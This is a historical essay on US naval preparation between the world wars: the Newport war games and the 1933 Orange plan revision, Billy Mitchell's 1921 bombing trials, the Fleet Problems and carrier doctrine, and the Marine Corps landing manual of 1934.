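The players of 1933 started from the number of battleships each side had, 15 for the United States and nine for Japan. The college assumed that a battle line's strength grew with the square of the number of equal ships in it, so the American line was stronger by 225 to 81. Japan could not accept a straight fight on those terms, but the two lines would be equal if six American battleships dropped out on the way across the Pacific. Japan's obvious course was to wear the Americans down with submarines, night torpedo attacks and aircraft based on its islands.

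The American team set out to relieve the Philippines without stopping to capture bases. It headed for Dumanquilas Bay, an undeveloped harbor in the south of the islands, because Manila might fall before the fleet arrived. The Japanese team attacked along the route. Vlahos describes two massive night torpedo attacks and writes that only seven American battleships came through undamaged.

The American fleet was still larger, and by the usual reckoning it had won, but Van Auken considered how its damaged ships would be repaired. A battleship with a hole below the waterline could stay afloat only while its pumps ran. Dumanquilas had no dock, and the one floating dock at Manila had been designed for the battleships of 1907, which were about half the size. Sending the ships back to Pearl Harbor for repairs would leave Japan in control of the western Pacific. If they stayed, they would sink to the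 bottom of the bay, and Japan would have the stronger fleet without fighting another battle.

Friedman (2017) writes in *Winning a Future War* that the Japanese battleships were also damaged but could go home for repairs. In Vlahos's version, they had not yet fought and were waiting to attack. The American position was hopeless in both versions.

The president of the college, Rear Admiral Luke McNamee, sent Van Auken's comments to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's professional head. Friedman found no sign in the war planners' files that any other game report had reached that level. He credits this report with the change to a step-by-step advance, and doubts that the Navy would otherwise have accepted a plan that gave up the Philippines. From 1935, every Big Game involved capturing island bases.

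The timing supports Friedman, but he concedes that the surviving files do not show exactly how the planners used the games. The Army students' plans of 1923 show that the idea was not new, and there had been warnings at Newport too. A 1928 game ended with only ten American battleships still afloat in the southern Philippines, and in 1931 Van Auken wrote that the United States had neither the ships nor the bases for a war with Japan. The 1933 game probably settled an old argument by continuing past the battle, where most planning for a decisive fleet action stopped, to the question of repairs.

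### Advice on ships and formations

Until 1934 the college was part of the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, which asked for the college's opinion on new warships. When the Navy asked for advice on its next aircraft carriers, the college's president replied with statistics on how players had used carriers in the 1930 games.

Carriers in the games often lost the use of their flight decks, which under the early rules only a shipyard could repair. Aircraft losses were also very high. Friedman credits this experience with two American strengths that Japan lacked: flight decks that a crew could repair quickly and a training program large enough to replace lost pilots.

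In a 1922 tactical game, Commander Roscoe MacFall, a student, arranged the fleet in circles instead of the usual columns, because ships crossing the Japanese islands might be attacked from any direction. His classmate Chester Nimitz, the future wartime commander of the Pacific Fleet, persuaded the fleet to try the formation, and by 1930 it was standard. It later proved well suited to protecting carriers.

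The college's advice on cruisers was less reliable. It recommended leaving torpedoes off them because most cruisers in its games sank with their torpedoes still aboard. In 1935 Rear Admiral Thomas Hart objected that every other navy's cruisers carried torpedoes. The college's evidence came from games of large fleet battles, and Friedman notes that it had not considered the smaller fights cruisers might have on the way to such a battle. The night battles in the Solomon Islands in 1942–43 were on this smaller scale.

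### Guesses in the rule book

Admiral William Sims, who made games the center of the course after 1919, put the scoring system to its most political use. The Washington treaty of 1922 was supposed to give the American and British fleets equal strength, but Sims used the college's tables to argue publicly that it left the British ahead. The tables overstated the muzzle velocity of Britain's main 15-inch gun so much that it outperformed the best American 16-inch gun. With a realistic figure, the British battle line was the weaker one. In the Hoover discussion, Friedman says Sims cheated to win attention for the college, though his book calls the figure only an error.

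The college reversed its verdict in 1930 and found the American fleet clearly superior. The Navy had modernized its battleships, and Friedman thinks the new answer was right. It was also convenient, because a former president of the college had helped negotiate the latest naval treaty and was about to become Chief of Naval Operations. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, a former head of the college's tactics department, reviewed the report and found its figures for the British gun inconsistent. The exact numbers made the college's comparisons look more objective than they were.

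Data on Japan were worse. The staff could estimate the thickness of a Japanese ship's side armor but not its deck armor, and they used American aircraft figures for both countries. They did not know about Japan's powerful new torpedo. The Navy learned only in 1936 that some Japanese battleships had become much faster. American codebreakers were following Japanese naval exercises, but nobody seems to have told the college what they learned about tactics, because the work was secret.

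The rules also left out luck. Damage built up steadily, so a single shell could not blow up a ship the way one destroyed the British battlecruiser *Hood* in 1941. Players often fought night battles, but the slow scoring gave them no feeling for the speed and confusion of a real one.

Students played the Japanese as capable officers much like themselves. Vlahos found racial stereotypes of the Japanese in the college's lectures and theses, but Friedman found that students did not treat them as stupid or inferior in the game papers. Friedman thinks this was a strength. American students playing Japan chose attrition and night torpedo attacks because Japan's position called for them, and the real Japanese navy planned the same things. The method worked less well where Japan did not act as an American officer would have. Players assumed that Japan would train enough pilots to replace its losses,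 as the United States did, but Japan failed to do so until 1944.

### The college loses its influence

In October 1934 the Navy moved the college into its school system, under the bureau that handled personnel. Friedman could not find out why. Many officers in the fleet had always thought the games artificial and too generous to aircraft. The Navy was also starting to expand and may have wanted the college to concentrate on teaching. In 1935 the new president, Rear Admiral Edward Kalbfus, answered a request for advice on the building program without mentioning any games. By the late 1930s the Navy was designing new cruisers, and there is no sign that it consulted the college.

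The college's graduates still carried its methods with them. The Navy's own War Plans Division accepted only officers who had attended.

### Was nothing a surprise?

In 1960 Nimitz, by then a retired admiral, told an audience at Newport that officers had played the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The usual version of the quotation makes an exception for the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. According to Logel, Nimitz and the college worked out that version by letter and finalized it in 1962.

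Taken literally, the remark is wrong. Friedman found no game that began with a carrier attack on Pearl Harbor. In preparing an estimate of the situation, players learned to weigh likely gains against likely losses, which discouraged such a gamble. Like the Orange plans, the games contained no South Pacific campaign and no invasion of Japan. No game made the Navy divide its fleet between two oceans, and none included radar or a large submarine campaign against Japanese trade. Players expected battleships to decide the war. Vlahos counted 71 tactical games in which battle lines met, 48 of them against the British, but the Navy never fought the great battle that players had rehearsed.

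Nimitz's claim is better supported if he meant that the war's main problems were familiar. Players had dealt with long supply lines, heavy aircraft losses, carrier battles and night torpedo attacks. The plan in a 1929 game called for sending 450,000 men to the Philippines and using 137 fleet oilers. In a December 1933 discussion, some officers doubted that blockade alone would defeat Japan and pointed to Japan's fear of air attacks on its cities. But 318 games were bound to include many things that later happened, so they would count as a forecast only if someone had known beforehand which ones to believe.

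One of the Hoover Institution's 2026 essays calls it a myth that the college won the Pacific war simply by doing its job well. The essay argues that the games mattered mainly because they trained a generation of officers, not because they changed particular decisions. Friedman's essay in the same collection still calls the 1933 change of plan the games' most spectacular result. There is broader evidence that the games influenced officers, but the 1933 report is the clearest case of a game's findings reaching the person who could act on them.

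### British and Japanese games

British training is a rough comparison. Friedman writes in his essay that in the 1930s students at the Royal Naval College mostly heard lectures and wrote papers. They had one lecture on naval aviation and one game, at the end of the course. A separate tactical school gave officers marks for aggressiveness even when their decisions turned out badly. Friedman thinks this suited the war against Germany and Italy, but that the lack of serious gaming left British plans for a war with Japan poorly examined. He admits that he may have misunderstood British games.

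The British prepared better than the Americans for night fighting, which could not be learned on a game floor. They practiced it with real ships, while the Americans mostly avoided such exercises for fear of accidents. The British won a night battle at Cape Matapan in 1941. In August 1942 the Japanese, who had also practiced night fighting, badly beat an Allied cruiser force in a night battle off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal.

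Japanese officers gamed their attack on Midway in the spring of 1942. Friedman describes the exercise as a run-through of their own operation, after which they asked what might go wrong. At Newport, a second team would have tried to defeat the operation during the game. According to a well-known postwar account by the Japanese naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, the umpire's dice roll gave American bombers nine hits, which sank two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the fleet whose plan they were testing, reduced the hits to three. One carrier then survived, and the other still sank but returned in the next stage of the game.

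Ugaki's ruling had some basis, because the bombers in the game came from Midway itself, and in the real battle the island's aircraft hit no carriers. Dive-bombers from American carriers sank all four Japanese carriers. Newport's rules would not have produced that result either, since they let a single bomb wreck a flight deck but not sink the ship. The important difference was that the college's staff made the final rulings at Newport, and they had no operation to launch within weeks. They could more easily accept bad news about a war that might be years away.

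### Prediction or practice

Most historians who have studied Newport value its war games more as training than as prediction. Vlahos writes that nobody can forecast a future war, and that the games kept officers mentally ready for combat. In his 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, Logel describes John Lillard's *Playing War* as an account of the games' importance in educating officers, and argues that the games built "habits of mind". He cites Nimitz's speech at Newport on 2 December 1941, five days before Japan attacked. Nimitz told the graduates that the college had strengthened their reasoning and that they could now work separately and still make decisions that fitted a general plan, but he did not claim that they knew what was coming.

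Some direct evidence suggests that the habits lasted. Friedman describes Nimitz's wartime command diary as one long estimate of the situation. Raymond Spruance, who had specialized in cruisers and both studied and taught at Newport, commanded carriers successfully at Midway and later said that the games had helped him. But other graduates who had played the games lost ships at night in the Solomons. Because all but one of the Navy's admirals had attended the college by the time the United States entered the war, historians cannot compare its graduates with similar officers who had not attended.

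The 1933 game was useful because it found a flaw in an actual plan, which is not quite prediction or training. Its finding also depended less than most on guesses about Japan, because any competent enemy would have fired torpedoes at the fleet and the Navy already knew the size of the dock at Manila.

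## Live tests at sea: the 1921 bombing trials and the Fleet Problems

The staff at Newport had to guess how much damage a bomb would do to a ship, but in 1921 the US Navy had a chance to measure it. The peace settlement had given the United States eleven German warships, on condition that it destroy or disarm them by 9 August. The Navy decided to use them as targets for bombs and guns, and in February it invited the Army to take part.

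Brigadier General William Mitchell, who commanded the Army's airmen in the trials, had led American combat aviation in France and wanted an independent air force equal to the Army and Navy. He had been telling Congress and the newspapers that aircraft could sink any battleship. *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (Correll, 2008) points out that if he was right, the Army's bombers had a claim to coastal defense, which came with a large share of a shrinking budget. The Navy had already tested bombs on the old battleship *Indiana* in 1920, and the officer in charge of gunnery thought the results made it improbable that bombs could destroy a modern battleship. But the planes had dropped only dummy bombs, and sailors had set off the real explosives by hand.

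### An ordnance test or a demonstration

Mitchell and the Navy wanted different things from the trials. On 10 May, a Navy captain explained that the main object was to learn the effect of the explosives, not to try out tactics, according to the minutes of the planning conferences, published as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921). The Navy would start with small bombs and work up to large ones, and a board of observers would go aboard the cruiser and battleship between attacks to inspect the damage. Mitchell said that once his men got going they would want to "follow up our attacks and push it". Another captain replied that this was all right for destroying a ship, but the Navy wanted to determine the explosives' effect.

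Under the rules, planes were to attack the battleship one at a time, and only while the control ship *Shawmut* displayed an all-clear signal. Nobody could use torpedoes, although Mitchell asked for them. The War Department got one change, a guarantee that the Army could make at least two hits with its largest, 2,000-pound bomb. On 18 May Mitchell said everything was satisfactory.

Correll argues that the Navy made the task as hard as it could, partly by anchoring the ships about 75 miles from the Army's base at Langley Field in Virginia. Mitchell asked for a site off Cape Hatteras, only 30 miles from shore. The Navy's representatives answered that this would require another base and that they would have preferred Cape Cod themselves. The minutes do not suggest a plot, though the distance did cut the time bombers could spend over the target.

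### The sinking of the *Ostfriesland*

The smaller ships sank easily. The Navy had planned eight waves of attacks on a submarine, but the first wave sank it with twelve bombs on 21 June. Army bombers sank a destroyer on 13 July and finished off the cruiser *Frankfurt* five days later.

The main target was the battleship *Ostfriesland*, which had survived a mine on the way home from the Battle of Jutland. Captain Alfred Johnson, who directed the air operations from the *Shawmut*, published the results that October. The table follows Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, but corrects a misprint in the weight of the fourth type of bomb.

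| Date | Weight of bomb | Service | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 250 pounds | Navy and Marines | 33 | 8 |
| 20 July | 550 pounds | Navy | 8 | 4 |
| 20 July | 600 pounds | Army | 11 | 1 |
| 21 July | 1,100 pounds | Army | 5 | 3 |
| 21 July | 2,000 pounds | Army | 7 | 0 |

Mitchell's crews broke the rules on both days. On the 20th they took off without waiting for orders and had to circle while the observers finished an inspection. After the first 1,100-pound bomb hit the next morning, the *Shawmut* withdrew its all-clear signal and radioed an order to stop, but the crews dropped four more bombs. The Army brigade explained that they had attacked too fast to see the signal change.

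The U.S. Department of Defense's *Aviation in the U.S. Army*, an official history, says the rules limited the last attack on the *Ostfriesland* to three 2,000-pound bombs and two direct hits, with an inspection after the first hit. Correll says Johnson added the three-bomb limit at the last minute. Mitchell ignored it and told the *Shawmut* that his planes would keep bombing until they had their two hits. But he had ordered his crews to miss, because he expected a bomb exploding in the water beside the ship to crush its hull, and a near miss would not count toward the two-hit limit. The first bomb fell at 12:18. A later one exploded close under the stern, and the ship rolled over and sank at 12:40.

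Johnson reported the Army airmen for disregarding orders. Years later he wrote that he did not see what else Mitchell could have done, since after his earlier boasts Mitchell would have looked ridiculous if the ship had stayed afloat. The Navy never found out what a 2,000-pound bomb would do on or inside a battleship. It also did not test its special armor-piercing bombs, but that was because of low cloud.

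### Two readings of the same trials

The *Ostfriesland* was at anchor, with no crew to work pumps or plug holes. The bombers flew at 2,000 feet or lower in good weather, followed a line of destroyers to the target, and met no fire. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*, a blog post based mostly on a book by the historian Thomas Wildenberg, reports that souvenir hunters from a tug had opened most of the ship's watertight doors. By the morning of the 21st the stern was already three feet low. A crew could probably have controlled the flooding from the first day's bombs, but it is less clear whether it could have saved the ship from the 2,000-pound bombs.

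The observers listed most of these conditions in their report but still concluded that the airplane was a powerful weapon, because every ship the planes attacked with live bombs had sunk. In August the Joint Board called the battleship "still the backbone of the fleet". It said that aircraft had added to the battleship's dangers without making it obsolete, and that the Navy needed aircraft carriers and better anti-aircraft guns. In his own report, which leaked to the press in September, Mitchell argued that bombers could easily destroy any ship, including the most modern battleship, and that enough of them would keep the country safe from invasion.

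Both sides paid too little attention to a less dramatic test on 29 June, which came closest to what bombers would have to do in a war because its target was the only one in the trials that moved. The Navy sent the old battleship *Iowa* toward the coast under radio control, and thirteen seaplanes had to search a wide stretch of sea for it. They found it and dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet, two of which hit. Johnson objected that the *Iowa* was a small target and that near misses could be deadly, and he estimated that 15 of the bombs would have hit a ship the size of the *Ostfriesland*. Mitchell had declined to take part because the bombs were not live, and when he changed his mind the Navy refused to let him in.

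### Later targets and real battles

In September 1923 Mitchell attacked two more old American battleships, the *Virginia* and the *New Jersey*. The War Department ordered that the first bombs fall from 10,000 feet. Only one of the bomber group's planes could bomb from that height, so mechanics worked through Labor Day to modify others. The later attacks came from 6,000 feet or lower. The *Virginia* sank within half an hour of an attack by seven planes. The *New Jersey* took longer because several bombs stuck in their racks. Mitchell announced that the problem of destroying ships from the air was "solved", though both ships had been at anchor and undefended.

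The Navy had a more modern target in 1924, the unfinished battleship *Washington*, which it had to scrap under the naval treaty of 1922. Its experts tested the hull with charges equivalent to three of the largest bombs and two torpedoes. The ship stayed afloat for four days without pumps and never leaned more than five degrees. An armor-piercing bomb without explosive, dropped from 4,000 feet, did not get through the armored deck. Another battleship finally sank the *Washington* with 14 shells.

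Time's *Direct Hits* summarized a report based on these tests, written in early 1925 by the General Board, a committee of senior naval officers. The board calculated that a bomb dropped from 12,000 feet would take 28 seconds to fall, and that a ship making 21 knots would travel almost 1,000 feet in that time. A half-degree error in the bombsight would put the bomb off by another 100 feet. British planes had dropped 114 bombs on their own target ship, the *Agamemnon*, from between 5,000 and 12,000 feet and missed every time. If bombers came lower to improve their aim, the board expected anti-aircraft guns to shoot them down and their bombs to fall too slowly to pierce the deck.

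The board was right about high-level bombing. At Midway in June 1942, Army B-17s repeatedly bombed Japanese ships from high altitude. The crews reported many hits but had made none on ships that were under way and turning to avoid the bombs. Wildenberg's book contrasts this failure with the success of carrier aircraft in the same battle, according to a Naval Historical Foundation *Book Review* (2014). Dive-bombers from the American carriers overcame the problem the board had calculated by releasing their bombs much lower, in a steep dive at the ship.

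The board was wrong about the safety of battleships. On 10 December 1941, Japanese naval bombers flying from bases in Indochina found the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. Both ships were moving at speed and firing back, though they had no fighter cover. They sank within about two hours, and the attackers lost three aircraft. Torpedoes did most of the damage. At least four hit each ship, whereas the *Washington* had withstood only two torpedo charges. The board had also relied on tests in which gunners hit cloth sleeves towed behind airplanes. Johnson admits in his 1959 history, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, that prewar tests showed the guns could not reliably hit high-flying aircraft. That changed only with radar and shells that exploded when they came close to a plane.

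Mitchell had therefore been right that aircraft could sink battleships at sea, but wrong to think that heavy bombs dropped from level flight had shown how. The Joint Board's verdict was reasonable for the aircraft of 1921, and its call for carriers was good advice. But the Board did not say by when its verdict might need changing, and the General Board repeated the verdict with more confidence in 1925. Johnson was more careful. He wrote in a 1921 article that aircraft would not seriously threaten ships more than 200 miles from shore until heavy bombers could fly from carriers, so his readers knew what development to watch for.

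The trials helped naval aviation, though less directly than is often claimed. The Navy set up its Bureau of Aeronautics in August 1921, but Congress had authorized it on 12 July, before the *Ostfriesland* sank. Mitchell kept attacking his superiors in public. A court-martial convicted him of insubordination in 1925, and he resigned the following year.

### How the Fleet Problems worked

The bombing trials tested what explosives did to steel, while the Navy used its 21 Fleet Problems, held from 1923 to 1940, to learn how ships and aircraft would find each other and fight. Planners wrote a scenario for two opposing forces, gave each an objective, and let the commanders decide how to reach it. Walker Mills, a recent writer on the exercises, notes that the side representing the United States was often short of ships and likely to lose. The exercises ranged from the Caribbean to Alaska and Hawaii.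 The ninth Problem, in 1929, used 72 percent of the Navy's battleships and more than half its first-line combat aircraft.

Nofi's *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010) describes every Fleet Problem, and The Tides of History's *Book Review* (2020) of the book explains some of the methods. Ships used fireworks or searchlights to represent gunfire, and umpires decided who had hit whom. Umpires found torpedo attacks especially hard to judge until the fleet began firing dummy torpedoes. After each Problem, up to several hundred officers spent days criticizing it and drawing up recommendations, so junior officers heard admirals explain their mistakes and the Navy had a written record to use the following year.

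The Fleet Problems included bad weather, broken machinery, fuel shortages and mistaken radio reports, which a game floor could not. But they also had to simulate some forces. The Navy had no carrier ready for the first four, so in 1923 two battleships stood in for carriers. One airplane representing a whole air group "destroyed" part of the Panama Canal with miniature bombs. According to MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*, the first American carrier, the *Langley*, took part from March 1925. Even then, its few planes often represented a much larger force.

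### Reeves and the raid on Panama

Captain Joseph Reeves, who had run the tactics department at Newport, took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft in 1925 and found that the *Langley*, a converted coal ship, was operating only about a dozen planes. After each landing, the crew cleared the deck by taking the plane below on an elevator. Reeves had them push it to the front of the deck instead, with a barrier to protect the parked planes from the next one to land. Once all the planes had landed, the crew moved them to the back, refueled and rearmed them, and launched them together. He also made everyone work much faster. Some experienced aviators thought this was dangerous, but within a few years the *Langley* was operating more than 40 planes with a good safety record.

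The number mattered because a carrier that could launch one large group could strike hard before the enemy replied. In January 1929 Reeves, now a rear admiral, tried this with the *Saratoga*, one of two huge new carriers that could each carry more than 80 planes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes the exercise in full. Reeves's side, commanded by Admiral William Pratt, had to disable the Panama Canal. Pratt had planned a roundabout approach with a large force, but the budget did not cover enough fuel for all the destroyers. Reeves proposed taking only the *Saratoga* and one cruiser.

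On 26 January the *Saratoga* began launching 70 planes at 5:48 a.m., about 140 miles from the canal. They reached two sets of locks at around seven and met little resistance. The umpires ruled the locks destroyed and the canal out of action.

Soon after the launch, enemy battleships came upon the *Saratoga* and "sank" it, and then a submarine "sank" it again, but the umpires kept it in the exercise. Earlier, the *Lexington*, the other side's carrier, had blundered to within 15 miles of battleships hidden in a squall. It should have counted as sunk, but the umpires ruled it damaged so that it could continue. There was also some cheating, though reviewers of Nofi's book may be right that this was rare. A cruiser that changed sides to escort the *Saratoga* went on sending reports to its old commander.

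In the critique, Admiral Henry Wiley, the fleet's commander, worried that officers were putting carriers in too much danger. Pratt thought disabling the canal was worth losing a carrier. Wiley's concern was sound. In June 1940, two German battleships caught and sank the British carrier *Glorious* off Norway. The exercise supported Pratt's view, but that result depended on the umpires' guess about how much damage 70 small aircraft could do to concrete and steel locks, which no one had tested with live bombs.

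### The practice attacks on Pearl Harbor

At dawn on Sunday, 7 February 1932, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell sent about 150 planes from the *Saratoga* and *Lexington* against Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies. He had left his battleships behind and approached from the north in bad weather. The raid was part of a joint exercise with the Army held just before that year's Fleet Problem, and it caught the defenders by surprise. The umpires still doubted that carriers could attack Oahu without serious danger to themselves if strong air forces defended it. In March 1938 Ernest King, who later led the Navy in World War II, used the *Saratoga* to surprise the island again.

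The Japanese attack of December 1941 resembled Yarnell's in the day of the week, the hour and the direction. American officers had foreseen the method and had twice seen it work in exercises, but they could not learn from an exercise whether or when Japan would take the risk. Everyone in an exercise also knows that an attack is coming within days, whereas the garrison in 1941 would have needed to search the sea in every direction for months, with too few long-range patrol planes. The umpires' doubt may have encouraged complacency, though it was reasonable for an island with alert fighters and working radar.

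In 1924, Mitchell also predicted an early-morning Japanese air attack on Pearl Harbor, but the Army's planners dismissed his forecast as "exaggerated" and "unsound". He expected the planes to fly from a nearby island that Japan had seized. The Navy's exercises came much closer to the means Japan used.

### Torpedoes, night battles and submarines

Live fire could have exposed the faults of the Mark 14, the main torpedo of American submarines and one of the worst American failures of the war. It had three faults that hid one another. It ran about ten feet too deep and often passed under its target. Its magnetic exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship's keel, often fired too early or not at all. When captains switched it off and relied on the contact exploder, the firing mechanism tended to fail on a square hit. The Navy did not correct all three until the autumn of 1943.

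Before the war, the Navy had never fired a Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead at a ship. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so crews practiced with water-filled heads that let them recover the torpedoes afterward. For safety, they usually set the torpedo to run under the target, and passing underneath counted as a hit. A torpedo with faulty depth control could therefore still be scored as a hit.

Johnson suggests that testing live torpedoes in 1921, as Mitchell had asked, might have revealed the faults found in wartime. A bracketed note added to his text by someone else says this is "not true", because the wartime warheads were entirely different. The correction is fair, but the bombing trials still show why live testing was worth the money. None of the Navy's 250-pound bombs that hit the *Frankfurt* exploded, and an exercise with dummy bombs would not have revealed that fault.

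The exercises also prepared the Navy poorly for fighting at night. Fear of collisions had limited night practice, which was reasonable in peacetime, but crews then had to learn in action. Radar came too late to help much, since the fleet only began testing a set at sea in early 1939. On the night of 14 November 1942, off Guadalcanal, the new battleship *Washington* used radar to hit a Japanese battleship at least nine times with its main guns in seven minutes. But Japanese shells and torpedoes sank or crippled all four destroyers with it, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Washington*.

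Submarines in the Fleet Problems mostly scouted for the fleet and attacked warships. Aircraft and sound detectors seemed to find them easily, so captains learned to stay deep and attack cautiously. In the first year of the war the Navy replaced dozens of captains, many for sinking too little. The boats were well suited to a campaign against merchant ships, but the exercises gave their crews no real practice for one. A 1930 international agreement forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship without first putting its crew in safety, and the United States dropped this restriction within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Russell (2021), in *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict*, calls the development of submarine doctrine "torturous and often ineffective", but notes that submarines went on to sink more than half of the Japanese tonnage lost.

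### British and Japanese carriers

Britain began with a long lead in carriers. It had the first one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but that same year it gave all its military aircraft to the new Royal Air Force. The Royal Navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939. Johnson, a lifelong opponent of a single air service, blames this arrangement for leaving Britain far behind the United States by 1942, but there were other reasons. British crews kept their planes in the hangar instead of parking them on deck, which limited the number aboard. British designers also expected to fight within reach of enemy airfields in Europe, so they gave their newest carriers armored flight decks, which left less room for planes. The *Illustrious*, which entered service in 1940, was designed for 36 planes, fewer than half as many as the *Saratoga*.

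The armor helped the *Illustrious* survive several heavy bombs from German dive-bombers in January 1941. In November 1940, the British had finally carried out the kind of harbor attack they planned in 1918, even though their planes were slow and old-fashioned. At Taranto, 21 biplanes from the *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action, mostly with torpedoes.

Japan started later, with British advisers, and its navy kept its own aircraft. Its aviators gained combat experience over China from 1937. In April 1941 the Japanese navy grouped its main carriers into a single fleet, and that December six of them launched about 350 planes against Pearl Harbor. Neither Britain nor the United States had organized such a striking force. American carriers usually worked in separate task forces, partly because the exercises had shown how easily an enemy could destroy a carrier it found. This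 was a reasonable precaution, since at Midway the Japanese kept four carriers together and lost all of them in a day.

### Was carrier doctrine ready before Pearl Harbor?

Murray writes that the Navy created its carrier doctrine before it had an operational carrier. The opposite view is that admirals continued to favor the battleship until the Japanese sank American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

Murray's claim is too strong. The Newport games gave officers useful ideas, including the circular formation, though Russell credits the Fleet Problems for that. But Reeves worked out how to launch and recover large groups of planes by experimenting on a real ship. In 1921 Johnson, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft, expected planes at sea to do little more than scout, direct gunfire and fight other planes, because heavy bombers could not land on a carrier. Changing that took years of work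 with aircraft and decks.

There is also good evidence that Pearl Harbor did not force the Navy's shift toward carriers. By December 1941 the Navy had seven large carriers and had ordered eleven of the new *Essex* class in 1940. It also had dive-bombers, experienced air groups and officers who had practiced long-range raids for more than a decade. The Navy could not have improvised any of this in the six months between Pearl Harbor and Midway.

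Battleships were still central to American plans, and the Navy was also building more of them. Its 1941 plan for the Pacific used carriers partly to draw the Japanese fleet within reach of the American battleships. The attack on Pearl Harbor made carriers the leading ships, but the loss of battleships there was only part of the reason. By the spring of 1942 the Navy had assembled several older battleships on the West Coast, but Nimitz kept them out of the Battle of Midway because they were too slow to accompany the carriers and he had too few ships and planes to protect them.

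The prewar exercises had given the Navy ships, aircraft and crews that could fight in 1942, but it developed the tactics for the massed carrier fleets of 1944 largely during the war. It still had to work out how to direct fighters by radar and coordinate the air groups of several ships. In June 1943 the Pacific Fleet issued common tactical instructions so that ships could move between task forces without retraining. *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995* (2020), the Navy's chronology, says the war must have disappointed officers who dreamed of another Jutland about as much as it disappointed the prophets of air power.

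## Landing exercises and the Marine Corps manual for amphibious assault

From 1935 the Orange plan depended on capturing Japanese-held islands, which carriers and battleships could not do alone. Troops would have to cross open water in small boats and take a defended beach. In the 1920s many officers thought this could not succeed.

### What Gallipoli seemed to prove

Their main evidence was the Gallipoli campaign of 1915, when British and French troops landed on an Ottoman peninsula to try to knock the Ottoman Empire out of the war. Hemler's *Getting the Shells to Fall Where You Want Them* (2020) describes units that came ashore on the wrong beaches, commanders who hesitated, and too little support from ships, aircraft and artillery. By January 1916 the Allies had given up and left. Commodore Roger Keyes, chief of staff of the naval squadron there, concluded that storming a defended beach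 in daylight was folly. In 1920 the American general William Haan argued more generally that men landing from boats would be mostly infantry, with limited ammunition and only the smallest guns, while the defender could bring up artillery and machine guns.

Haan was thinking of a long coast that an army could reinforce by land. Defenders of a small Pacific island could expect no reinforcements once the American fleet controlled the surrounding sea. But the island would have fewer landing places, and its defenders could watch most of them.

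### Ellis's study of Micronesia

The Marine Corps already had the job of holding advanced bases for the fleet. Before the First World War it had practiced defending them, assuming that marines would occupy them with little or no fighting. That assumption became doubtful when Japan gained the German islands. In 1921 Major Earl Ellis, a staff officer, worked out what taking the islands by force would involve. John Lejeune, the commandant of the Corps, approved Ellis's study, *Advanced Base Operations in Micronesia*, on 23 July.

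Ellis planned to take the Marshalls first and then move west through the Carolines to Yap and the Palau islands. The Habele Institute reproduces his text, which is detailed enough to compare with what happened in the war. Ellis thought a landing would "entirely succeed or fail practically on the beach". He wanted transports to approach in darkness and land their troops at daybreak, at several points, without pausing between ship, boat and beach. Supporting ships would fire from the flanks so that they could keep firing until the boats were close to shore. Each transport would carry a complete fighting unit, since reorganizing troops at sea would waste ships and time. He estimated that capturing the Marshalls would require nine regiments, or 18,000 men.

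The short biography of Ellis in the Marine Corps's 1992 reprint of the study exaggerates when it claims that the real campaign differed from his plan only where technology had changed. Ellis wanted to attack the main atolls of the Marshalls simultaneously, including Wotje and Jaluit, but in 1944 the Americans bypassed both and left their garrisons cut off. His worked example assigned one regiment to occupy Kwajalein and six neighboring atolls and islands, whereas the Americans sent two divisions to Kwajalein alone. He also credited Americans with an inborn racial advantage in intelligence and endurance, though he warned that the Japanese were resourceful and experienced at landings. His advice on how to land was more useful than his campaign plan.

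Ellis died in May 1923, probably from drinking, in the Palau islands. He had gone there posing as a civilian to look at Japanese defenses.

### The Fleet Marine Force and its manual

In its first exercises, the Corps fell far short of what Ellis had described. In early 1924 a regiment landed on Culebra, a small island off Puerto Rico, with too few boats, a superficial bombardment and badly stowed supplies, according to *Evolution of Modern Amphibious Warfare, 1920-1941*, a chapter of the Marine Corps' official history. A 1925 exercise in Hawaii went more smoothly, but its 1,500 marines represented a force of 42,000. The Corps then held no landings for years because it had to send men to Nicaragua and China and to guard the mail at home.

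The Joint Board made landing operations an official Marine task in 1927, but the Corps had no permanent force to train for it. General John Russell, the assistant commandant, proposed one, and in December 1933 the Navy created the Fleet Marine Force as part of the fleet, with its own commander and staff. The force had about 3,000 men in August 1934. In 1939 it still had only 3,422 of the Corps' 17,500 enlisted men.

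On 14 November 1933 the Marine Corps Schools at Quantico, Virginia, cancelled classes and put staff and students to work on a textbook for the new force. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' history *Progress and Purpose*, they listed everything that had to happen in a landing from beginning to end, committees merged the lists into an outline, and some 70 officers discussed it in January. Other committees then wrote the chapters, finishing in June 1934. Students had spent part of the previous school year on the British official history of Gallipoli. *Development of Medical Doctrine* reports that Major Pedro del Valle, who had worked on an earlier draft, recalled using studies of the campaign as examples of what not to do.

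The *Tentative Manual for Landing Operations* divided a landing into six problems.

| Problem | The manual's answer |
|---|---|
| Command | A naval officer commands the whole operation; the landing force commander and the heads of the naval groups serve under him as equals |
| Naval gunfire | Ships take the place of field artillery and fire to a fixed schedule |
| Air support | Outnumber the enemy's aircraft three to one; scout, direct gunfire, lay smoke and attack the defenders |
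| Ship to shore | Treat the crossing as part of the attack; numbered boats advance in waves behind guide boats, and each transport brings enough boats for a reinforced battalion |
| Securing the beachhead | Push inland quickly, open communications with the ships and get artillery ashore |
| Supply | Load each ship so that troops can reach what they need first, even if this wastes space; a naval beach party and a Marine shore party clear the beach |

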